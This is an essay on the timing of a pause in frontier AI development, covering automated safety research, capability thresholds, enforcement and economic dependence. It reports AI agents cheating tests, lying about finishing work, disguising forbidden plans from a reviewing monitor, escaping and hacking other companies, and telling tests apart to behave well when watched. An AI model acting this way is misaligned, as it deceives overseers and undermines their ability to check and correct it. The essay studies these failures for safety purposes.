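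The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a judgment, and it is high. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and typical answers in surveys of AI researchers are between 5 and 10 percent. If all hazards are smaller by the same factor, the best start date doesn't change, because mA and w both shrink by that factor. But the pause reduces the risk by much less. With a 5 percent risk at full speed, a year's pause at the start would lower it to about 0.6 percent. Many people would still accept a year's delay for that, but the case for pausing is much weaker than when the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent.

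The two assumptions that change the best start date are how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve and how much of what researchers learn today will still apply to later models. Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, but these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one.

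## Whether stronger models make a pause more useful for safety research

People who would wait for stronger models before pausing claim that these models are better to study, because they misbehave in ways weaker ones can't, and that they are better research assistants. They also expect findings from these models to still apply to the next ones. Gan had to assume values for the last two claims, but experiments in 2026 give some idea of how plausible all three are.

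### Studying stronger models

Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of the time couldn't act as coherent agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little misbehaviour to examine. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

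Today's models offer more to study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples. No 2023 model could have escaped and hacked other companies as OpenAI's agents did.

But researchers learned more from weak models than the comparison with bacteria suggests. By 2022 they had formally described reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what people wanted. Cheating on coding tests is an example of this. In 2025 they discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested 17 models for this effect and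 found it in both weaker and stronger ones.

Amodei's argument explains why a pause in 2026 would achieve more than one in 2023, but it gives little reason to wait any longer. If today's models offer almost endless material for research, researchers wouldn't run out during a pause that started now. Someone who wants to wait has to argue that the next models will misbehave in important ways that no current model can. That is plausible for some kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving overseers for months at a time. Bostrom probably has something similar in mind when he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can examine AGI itself.

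### AI systems as research assistants

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on a safety problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies, working in parallel and sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

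The agents' methods worked less well on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second best scored 0.75 on maths and made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's real training system, it made no significant difference, though they suspect their test was too simple. They also caught the agents cheating. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.

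*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered a wider range of problems and recruited far more people for comparison. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and building on whatever scored best. On a final benchmark that the agents never saw while working, their top method reduced all ten failures.

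The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. They worked on seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. In three of these, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150.

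But the researchers had to submit their ideas untested, while the agents learned from about 150 scored attempts at each failure. The agents' best results were also partly luck, because each was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. The agents may not have had better ideas, but they could easily try far more of them, as long as a score showed which ones worked. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

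People matter more when the job is deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans still played a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas.

Agents are also weaker at interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 tasks, using a tool that splits a small model's internal activity into 131,072 features, many of which match recognisable concepts. The agents had to find the feature that best represented a given concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent, running on the Chinese model Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features that human experts had chosen.

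The best agents almost matched the experts at finding features that responded only to the right concept, scoring 92.9 against 98.9. They did much worse at finding features that steer the model's answers towards the concept when amplified, with a top score of 31.5 against 57.8. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

Tan and colleagues gave all ten agents the same tasks, so their results also hint at how much a stronger assistant helps. The agents' ranking followed their general ability fairly closely (rank correlation 0.8), so stronger models do seem to make better researchers. But their overall scores ran only from 50 to 66, a smaller gap than that between the best agent and the experts. Tools can also limit what an assistant achieves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that current tools for looking inside models haven't clearly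 helped the agents that use them.

### Why AI may help capability research more

Dickens expects AI to speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability gains are easier to measure. The people who build and study automated safety researchers largely agree. A company that wants a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark, change something and try again. A safety researcher wants to know whether a model will do something terrible after release, and can't test that directly by giving it the chance. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how well the results reflect the real danger.

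Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but harder failures may show up only when a model works by itself for days.

There is little evidence of how large the difference is. AI has made some striking gains in capability research, such as Claude's 52-fold speedup of a small training program. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the training program is an unusually well-defined target, and a count of experiments is weak evidence of what researchers learned from them. Safety research may also have an advantage because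 some of it needs little computing power. The agents in the August experiment needed only one chip per attempt, whereas testing ideas for the largest models takes enormous computing power, which extra AI researchers can't replace.

Whether AI helps capability research more than safety research matters much less during a real pause, because nobody may improve frontier models and only the speed of safety research counts. But if a slowdown lets capability research continue, stronger assistants could put safety further behind. The comparison also matters before a late pause, because each month of progress towards a more useful safety assistant gives capability researchers a better assistant too.

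### Whether findings carry over to later models

Gan found a reason to delay a pause only if lessons from weaker models go out of date. But if those lessons go out of date too quickly, what researchers learn during a late pause will also be useless by the end of takeoff.

The training methods from the August experiment still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used. This was partly because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. When the agents worked towards only one, the results didn't generalise. But even the larger models were tiny compared with frontier models.

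In a more realistic test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 percent. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72 percent.

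This resembles an older model aligning its successor, which a company would need during takeoff, but the experiment provides little evidence about how a model would cope with a much stronger successor. Sonnet 5 was nearly as capable as the model it was training, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general ability. It was also trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge it.

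Chen, Lee and colleagues studied the step from weaker to stronger models more directly. They trained a forecasting system on results from 12 weaker models, then had it predict which bad habits five stronger models would pick up from unfamiliar training data. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did about as well when the researchers divided the models at random instead of by strength, so predicting stronger models from weaker ones doesn't seem to have been harder. Frontier models without that training scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The system also beat a simpler forecaster that could see how weaker models had reacted to the same data.

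These results suggest that some lessons about how training goes wrong apply to more than one model. But they cover only a modest increase in capability. The stronger group included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are far behind the frontier of December 2026. The researchers also trained each model on only about 1,000 examples and measured its behaviour with multiple-choice questions.

A good safety record carries over to newer models much less reliably. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four, with increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found that, between releases, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded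 more often against GPT and Claude models and less often against Pixtral and Qwen models.

Neither comparison proves that a safety method stopped working, because companies change many things between releases, including how much safety training they do. But researchers who had tested a model thoroughly during a pause would still have to test its successor. They may also not know what to look for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some failures are too minor in weak models for anyone to write a test, yet could become dangerous in stronger ones. Researchers can't carry over a fix for a failure that hasn't appeared yet, which is probably the best reason to think some research has to wait for stronger models.

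### Whether people can trust the work

A stronger model can do more safety research, but people still have to check whether that research is right. Under a common plan for automating safety research, each generation of AI agents helps decide whether the next is safe. If one generation has hidden aims, it could sabotage the research, and every later assessment would rely on flawed research. In October 2026, an Anthropic stress test showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

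Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever tried to sabotage it. Human judgment is unreliable on some of the most important questions in safety research, such as how much we can learn from a set of tests about a much more capable model. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents can also make mistakes that few people would, such as saving a secret test of whether a model is scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which the model could then read. And because copies of the same model share blind spots, a thousand results that agree may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result.

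Other sciences correct their errors through testing. Physicists gave up the aether, a substance thought to carry light, because of experiments and a better theory. But in AI safety, the first sign that an assessment was too optimistic may be a dangerous model that is already in use.

Researchers have already seen milder versions of these problems. In the August experiment, a monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed their proposals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't think these agents were trying very hard to avoid detection, so a more determined one might be harder to catch.

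*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, describes agents that often pursued a metric but missed the purpose of the task. When the researchers repeated a run, the new agents tended to choose the same strategies and fail in the same ways, which supports the worry about shared blind spots. The agents tested in *Aligning Autoresearch* weren't good enough at finding where cheating had undermined research, so using AI to check AI isn't yet a solution. Agreement with human researchers can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) covers six analyses in which an agent's explanations seemed to match those of human researchers, but the match hid problems with how people evaluate such agents.

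All this weakens the case for waiting for stronger models. If people can check only so much work, human review will soon limit how much a faster assistant can help, as it did with code at Anthropic. Stronger assistants also produce work that is harder to check, and they would be better at hiding sabotage. The best time to pause may therefore be when assistants are useful but people can still catch most of their mistakes.

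Stronger assistants would be much more useful for safety research if researchers found a reliable way to supervise work they can't judge directly. One approach is to break the work into smaller pieces that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods will be enough, because nobody has a good way to combine many pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason. An early pause could provide time to solve this problem.

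### Why automated research still needs time

In an essay about restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith argues that the time a pause provides would still matter even if AI did nearly all the safety research and could do years of it in a few days. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. He wants to automate safety research because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he thinks the automated researchers would still need enough time at each stage of development to make the next generation safe.

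Experiments take time no matter how many agents work on them. If a failure shows up only after a model has worked by itself for three days, a thousand agents can test a thousand ideas at once, but they must wait three days before they can improve on any of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI progresses twice as quickly, each generation has half as long to do safety research before a stronger one replaces it.

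Carlsmith would rather apply restraint at every new level of capability than spend all the extra time in one long pause. Developers could move on once they had met the safety standard for the next level. Researchers could then study each generation of models and use it as an assistant, without having to guess in advance which one would be most useful. This resembles the conditional pauses proposed in 2023, except that developers would expect to stop many times.

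He also thinks a delay doesn't have to reduce the risk from AI by much to be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for at least a few years. If he is right, a pause could be worthwhile even with today's assistants, and stronger assistants would only affect whether pausing later would be better still.

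A pause also has to leave automated safety researchers enough computing power and access to capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would instead use a pause to make people more intelligent, because they think today's humans aren't clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. For anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, how long the pause can last matters more than the quality of AI assistants.

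### The experiment that would settle it

To find out whether waiting helps, researchers would have to measure how much safety progress a month of work produces with models of different strengths, and how much of that progress carries over to later models. They could give several teams the same safety problem, a month to work on it, and the same computing power. Some teams would study a weak model and others a strong one. Within each group, some teams would have last year's AI assistants, some this year's, and some none. This would separate the benefit of studying a stronger model from the benefit of using a stronger assistant.

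The researchers would then apply each team's methods, unchanged, to a newer and more capable model that none of the teams had seen. They would test it for the original problem and for failures they hadn't told the teams about. Comparing each method's results on the two models would show how much less effective it was on the newer one. To reduce the problem of trust, people outside the teams would have to design the tests and keep them secret from the agents.

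The results would favour waiting if this year's assistants achieved several times as much as last year's and little of the work on weak models carried over to stronger ones. If the newer assistants made only a modest difference, or most of the lessons carried over, the results would favour starting now. The companies with the strongest models are best placed to run the experiment. They would have to repeat it with each generation, because a trend measured on today's models might not continue through takeoff.

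## Whether a threshold can be recognised and acted on in time

Even if the experiment favoured waiting, a late pause would still need somebody to notice that AI had reached the threshold, somebody with the authority to order a stop, and some way of making companies obey. All of this would have to happen before the models became too dangerous, while AI kept improving.

### Noticing the Automated Coder

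The Automated Coder threshold is defined by a choice that no company will ever have to make, so a company could reach it without any visible event. The company will probably use the first such model internally for a while before releasing it to customers. Outsiders have to infer that the threshold has been reached from indirect evidence, most of which the companies hold.

The amount of code written is the most obvious clue, although Anthropic admits that its engineers' eightfold increase overstates the real gain in productivity. In July, one of METR's *Notes* argued that, on standard economic assumptions, an increase of that size implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Self-reported gains are around four times for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, and around two times in a METR study. METR (2026) points out that both figures came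 with strong cautions.

Staff surveys aren't much better. METR's (2026) May review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, because it relied on a survey with too few respondents and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The best method would be an experiment that compares researchers working with and without AI. METR's trials found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, while newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up. But in February METR (2026) reported problems with this method too.

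Benchmarks are easy to run but hard to interpret. Only a few good ones test whether agents can improve the algorithms used to train AI, and most of those have no human baseline, or have one for only 8 or 40 hours of work. Many of the problems resemble textbook exercises, so an agent could solve them without being able to improve a frontier lab's highly tuned code. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular coding benchmark.

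Even a company with all the evidence may not know which side of a threshold it is on. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a law had required a pause at a factor of two, the decision would have depended on a difference much smaller than the margin of error in any of these estimates.

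METR's answer also came late. METR thought that models existing on 15 July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but it published this view 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR had far more access than outsiders usually get, so a regulator without that access would probably have taken longer.

Companies and models might also deliberately distort the results. A company that would face tighter limits if its models scored too well could train them to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks assessors could usually catch this by giving the models extra training on research tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's records for evidence of the deception.

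It may be harder to catch a model that does this without its developer's knowledge. In November, METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that knows when its alignment is being tested can behave well during the test, and assessors would then learn little about how it behaves otherwise.

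### What the public data show about speed

Outsiders might see AI improving faster as the milestone approaches, even if they can't see the milestone itself. The most striking public evidence is the perplexity scores (lower is better) that OpenAI published for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The models were tested after pretraining but before the later training that makes them useful assistants.

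Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, would have predicted a slowdown.

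This doesn't necessarily mean that AI was speeding up the research. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had. The steep part of the curve would then be a period of catching up, which should end. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test sample was small.

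gw's explanation fits the dates well, and METR's analysis can't rule it out with so few models since February. But it doesn't make the recent progress any less real. It mainly affects whether people should expect the pace to continue.

A more serious problem with using perplexity as an alarm is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although nearly three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from teaching models to reason. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. An alarm based on perplexity would not have gone off when reasoning models arrived.

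Since February the mismatch has reversed, with perplexity improving much faster than before while two broader capability indices show no such acceleration. On 5 December METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note proposing it less thoroughly than its usual research. For now, two reasonable ways of measuring progress lead to different conclusions about whether its pace changed this year.

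Researchers also disagree about the cause of the speedup at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI. This fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

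METR's team thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. The dispute over the cause matters if the threshold is that AI is automating AI research, because nobody could be sure that AI had crossed it. A threshold based on the speed of progress, whatever the cause, would avoid this dispute.

Public data also arrive late. OpenAI's curve bends in February, but the company didn't publish it until 22 November. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. If companies had to stop at a certain loss, they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training that comes after pretraining),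 which has alignment problems of its own.

Nobody knows which level of perplexity is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Regulators who chose a threshold would therefore be guessing, even if every company measured perplexity honestly and published the result the same day.

### Ordering a stop and enforcing it

Governments can act quickly once they decide to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing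 requirement.

But the June order was about deployment, which is much easier to control than development. Anyone can check whether a company has withdrawn a model by trying to use it, but checking that a company has stopped improving its models requires knowing what its data centres are doing. Export controls may also be a poor legal tool for stopping development, since a company that trains a model in its own country and keeps it there may not be exporting anything.

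The AI Futures Project thinks the US could enforce a domestic pause on development. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient to check how companies use their computing power, though the group would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. Rules that restrict the use of AI in research are harder to enforce, because auditors have to judge whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The group expects them to manage this "with some iteration". Iteration takes time, so this is a bigger problem for a rule that starts a few months before the danger than for one that starts years before.

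The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government clearer powers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm.

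The bill wouldn't provide a pause triggered by a threshold, though. According to Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, officials could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend. A model that takes over most of a company's research, as its developer intends, wouldn't meet that definition.

The bill's prospects looked poor in the autumn. In mid-September, the Associated Press asked members of Congress from both parties about AI legislation and was told that none would advance. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three senators were promoting their own AI bills that week, including a separate kill switch bill, and that none could say when the Senate might vote. Senator Mark Warner said Congress never does anything until it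 has "a holy heck moment".

If Warner is right, better measurement won't be enough to make a threshold pause work, because the Automated Coder will probably arrive without an event that frightens anyone, and the frightening event may come only after models have become much more dangerous. The June order is some evidence against this, because officials acted within existing powers and didn't need a vote. They could do so again, but only if they were willing.

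An international pause would take far longer to arrange than a domestic one, because countries can take years to agree, as they have in nuclear arms talks. No country can order a foreign company to stop training the way the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models.

### How early the order has to come

Gan's model of takeoff makes it possible to estimate how much these delays matter. The calculation that follows is original and isn't in Gan's paper. It uses only the path that a lab follows at full speed, where capability F runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. After t months, capability is

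F = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9(2^(t/12) − 1)/1.828]

The term 2^(t/12) represents growing computing power, which doubles the speed of research every year. The logarithm represents the further speedup from better models. The number 1.828 makes F reach 1 at month 18.

On this path the lab breaks the limit on risk in Gan's main scenario, 0.0492 a month for three companies together, at month 13.1. Capability has then covered 35 percent of the scale. To keep within the limit, a pause has to take effect by month 13.1, so the order has to come earlier by however long it takes to work:

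| Time from order to effect | Latest date for the order | Capability on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 12.1 | 30% |
| 3 months | Month 10.1 | 21% |
| 6 months | Month 7.1 | 12% |
| 12 months | Month 1.1 | 1% |
| 24 months | 11 months before the Automated Coder | Below the scale |

With a six-month delay, officials would have to act at about month 7, when capability would have covered only about 12 percent of the range and possibly before anything alarming had happened. Capability would almost triple between the order and the deadline.

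Recognising month 7 would also be very hard. Capability rises slowly at first, so a small error in measuring it becomes a large error in the date. If assessors could measure capability only to within 10 percentage points, a reading of 12 percent could correspond to any time from about month 1.5 to month 10.2. If it were month 10.2, an order that takes six months to take effect would do so in month 16.2, three months after the lab broke the limit and about two months before the end of takeoff.

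There is a little more time than the table suggests, because step hazard, which is half of the total in Gan's model, disappears when the lab stops. A pause that took effect by about month 14.9 would immediately bring the hazard back under the limit, although the lab would already have been over it for almost two months. If that were acceptable, a pause that takes six months to take effect could be ordered as late as month 8.9, with capability at 17 percent.

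A faster takeoff would shrink the margin much more. If takeoff took nine months instead of 18, and each step up the scale were as dangerous as before, the lab would break the limit at about month 4.8, so a six-month order would have to come more than a month before the Automated Coder arrived. The November forecasts and the METR assessment both make a takeoff shorter than 18 months quite plausible. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats that assessment as evidence that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought, because Anthropic sped up without its computing power growing any faster. He still thinks computing power could limit progress later. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks, so officials who relied on the public version would be missing some of the best evidence about how long they had.

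The exact months depend on the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, so the pattern matters more. In the 18-month case, a pause ordered at the Automated Coder milestone could need a year to take effect and still be just in time. A pause ordered well into takeoff, when research is supposed to be most productive, would have to take effect within a month or two. Delay is therefore a much stronger objection to a takeoff pause than to a threshold pause, provided people notice the threshold.

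### What preparation can shorten

Auditors who already work inside a company could save the most time in detecting the signal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for METR's assessment of Anthropic, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They started on 12 August and published on 5 November, almost three months later. If outsiders began the same work in month 10 of Gan's path, capability would rise from 21 to 34 percent of the scale before they reported.

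Permanent auditors wouldn't have to negotiate access or learn how the company works, so they could perhaps update an estimate in weeks. But they would still have the same noisy evidence, which METR's team thought was consistent with a speedup of anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times. Auditors would also need permission to show the government whatever they found. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the METR assessment to protect information that could help other developers, but a regulator could hardly order a pause based on a conclusion it wasn't allowed to check.

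Agreeing on a trigger beforehand shortens the decision, because officials then only have to decide whether a company has crossed it. Jakub Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity is one example, and Sam Altman points out that the labs have already promised, under the White House Accords, to establish safety standards. But METR's review shows that people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A trigger that responded to any one of several measures would be harder to evade than a limit on perplexity alone, but it would also cause more false alarms, which is a serious drawback if pauses are expensive.

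Pilots mainly help with enforcement. For example, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote a small share of their resources to published safety research, and adjusting the rules as auditors learn to apply them. Companies and regulators could argue about what counts as safety research while little depends on the answer. Because the group thinks the US could impose a simple pause today, pilots probably wouldn't make a domestic order take effect much sooner, but they would make it harder to evade and less costly.

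Preparation could save much more time for an international pause, because countries can build ways of checking on each other before they reach an agreement. The Institute for Progress recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, with shared hardware for testing and prizes for solutions. It also recommends that intelligence agencies work on monitoring foreign computing power without the other side's cooperation, and that the US use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for managing rapid progress.

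None of this removes the need to negotiate, and nobody has measured how many months it would save. If an agreement still took two years, work on it would have to begin about 11 months before the Automated Coder in the 18-month example. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that means starting by about January 2027 at the latest, and the date may already have passed.

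## Why stopping gets harder as economies and militaries depend on AI

If an agreement takes two years to negotiate, stopping may get harder in the meantime. Advocates of an early pause believe it would, because AI keeps becoming more profitable and more useful to governments. But a pause would leave running the models that businesses already depend on. It would mostly threaten investors, who have paid in advance for much better models, and the edge that governments want to keep over rival countries.

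| What people depend on | One country halts training | All leading countries halt training | Somebody withdraws existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models already in use | Little harm at first | Little harm | Severe harm |
| Progress that investors have paid for | Large losses, mostly in that country | Large losses everywhere | Larger losses |
| An edge over rival countries | Shrinks every month | Stays about the same if everyone complies | Shrinks at once unless rivals do the same |

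### Businesses that use today's models

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten because researchers count different things. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026. Use is higher among firms with at least 250 employees, for which Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a recent average of 40.7 percent, up from around 30 percent in February.

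Payment records give a higher figure. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that a figure of 55.9 percent for that month covers only businesses in the records of Ramp, a payments company. He adds that the consultancy McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten comes from 1,719 respondents, more than a third of whom work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census figure is probably the best guide to the whole US economy.

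Businesses can use AI without depending on it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The executives averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026 in which 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their number of employees. Both surveys predate the summer of 2026, when AI began improving much faster, so they probably understate how much businesses rely on it now.

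A business that couldn't work without AI would still have its AI during a halt to frontier training. Losing the improvements it expected would be disappointing but rarely an emergency. The harm would grow slowly as the models' knowledge went out of date and attackers found new ways around their safeguards. Fixing either problem can require some training, so a long pause would need an exception for small updates, and companies would try to broaden that exception.

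Withdrawing models would be much more disruptive. In June, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models for nearly three weeks, customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. They would not have those alternatives if governments recalled every model above a certain level. A firm that had already replaced its staff with AI might have no one left who knew how to do the work. This dependence therefore matters most if the models in use during a late pause turn out to be too dangerous to keep running.

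### Investors who have paid for better models

The money at stake has grown quickly. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its data centre business brought in 93 percent of that, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The company made a profit of $65.3 billion and expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter.

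AI developers' share prices depend even more on expected future profits. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading, 19 November. If its profits never grew, it would have to earn $175 billion a year, about two thirds of what Nvidia now earns, to give investors a 10 percent return at that price.

A standard formula shows why a pause would hurt such a company even if it kept all its customers. If profits grow at a steady rate g and investors want a return of r, the company is worth

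annual profit / (r − g)

At a discount rate of 10 percent and expected growth of 7 percent, a company that earns $3 billion a year is worth $100 billion. If a pause cuts expected growth to 4 percent, the company is worth $50 billion, although it earns as much as before. Real companies don't grow at one rate forever, but lower expected growth still reduces their value. Investors in AI have paid for growth, and many expect it to come from better models.

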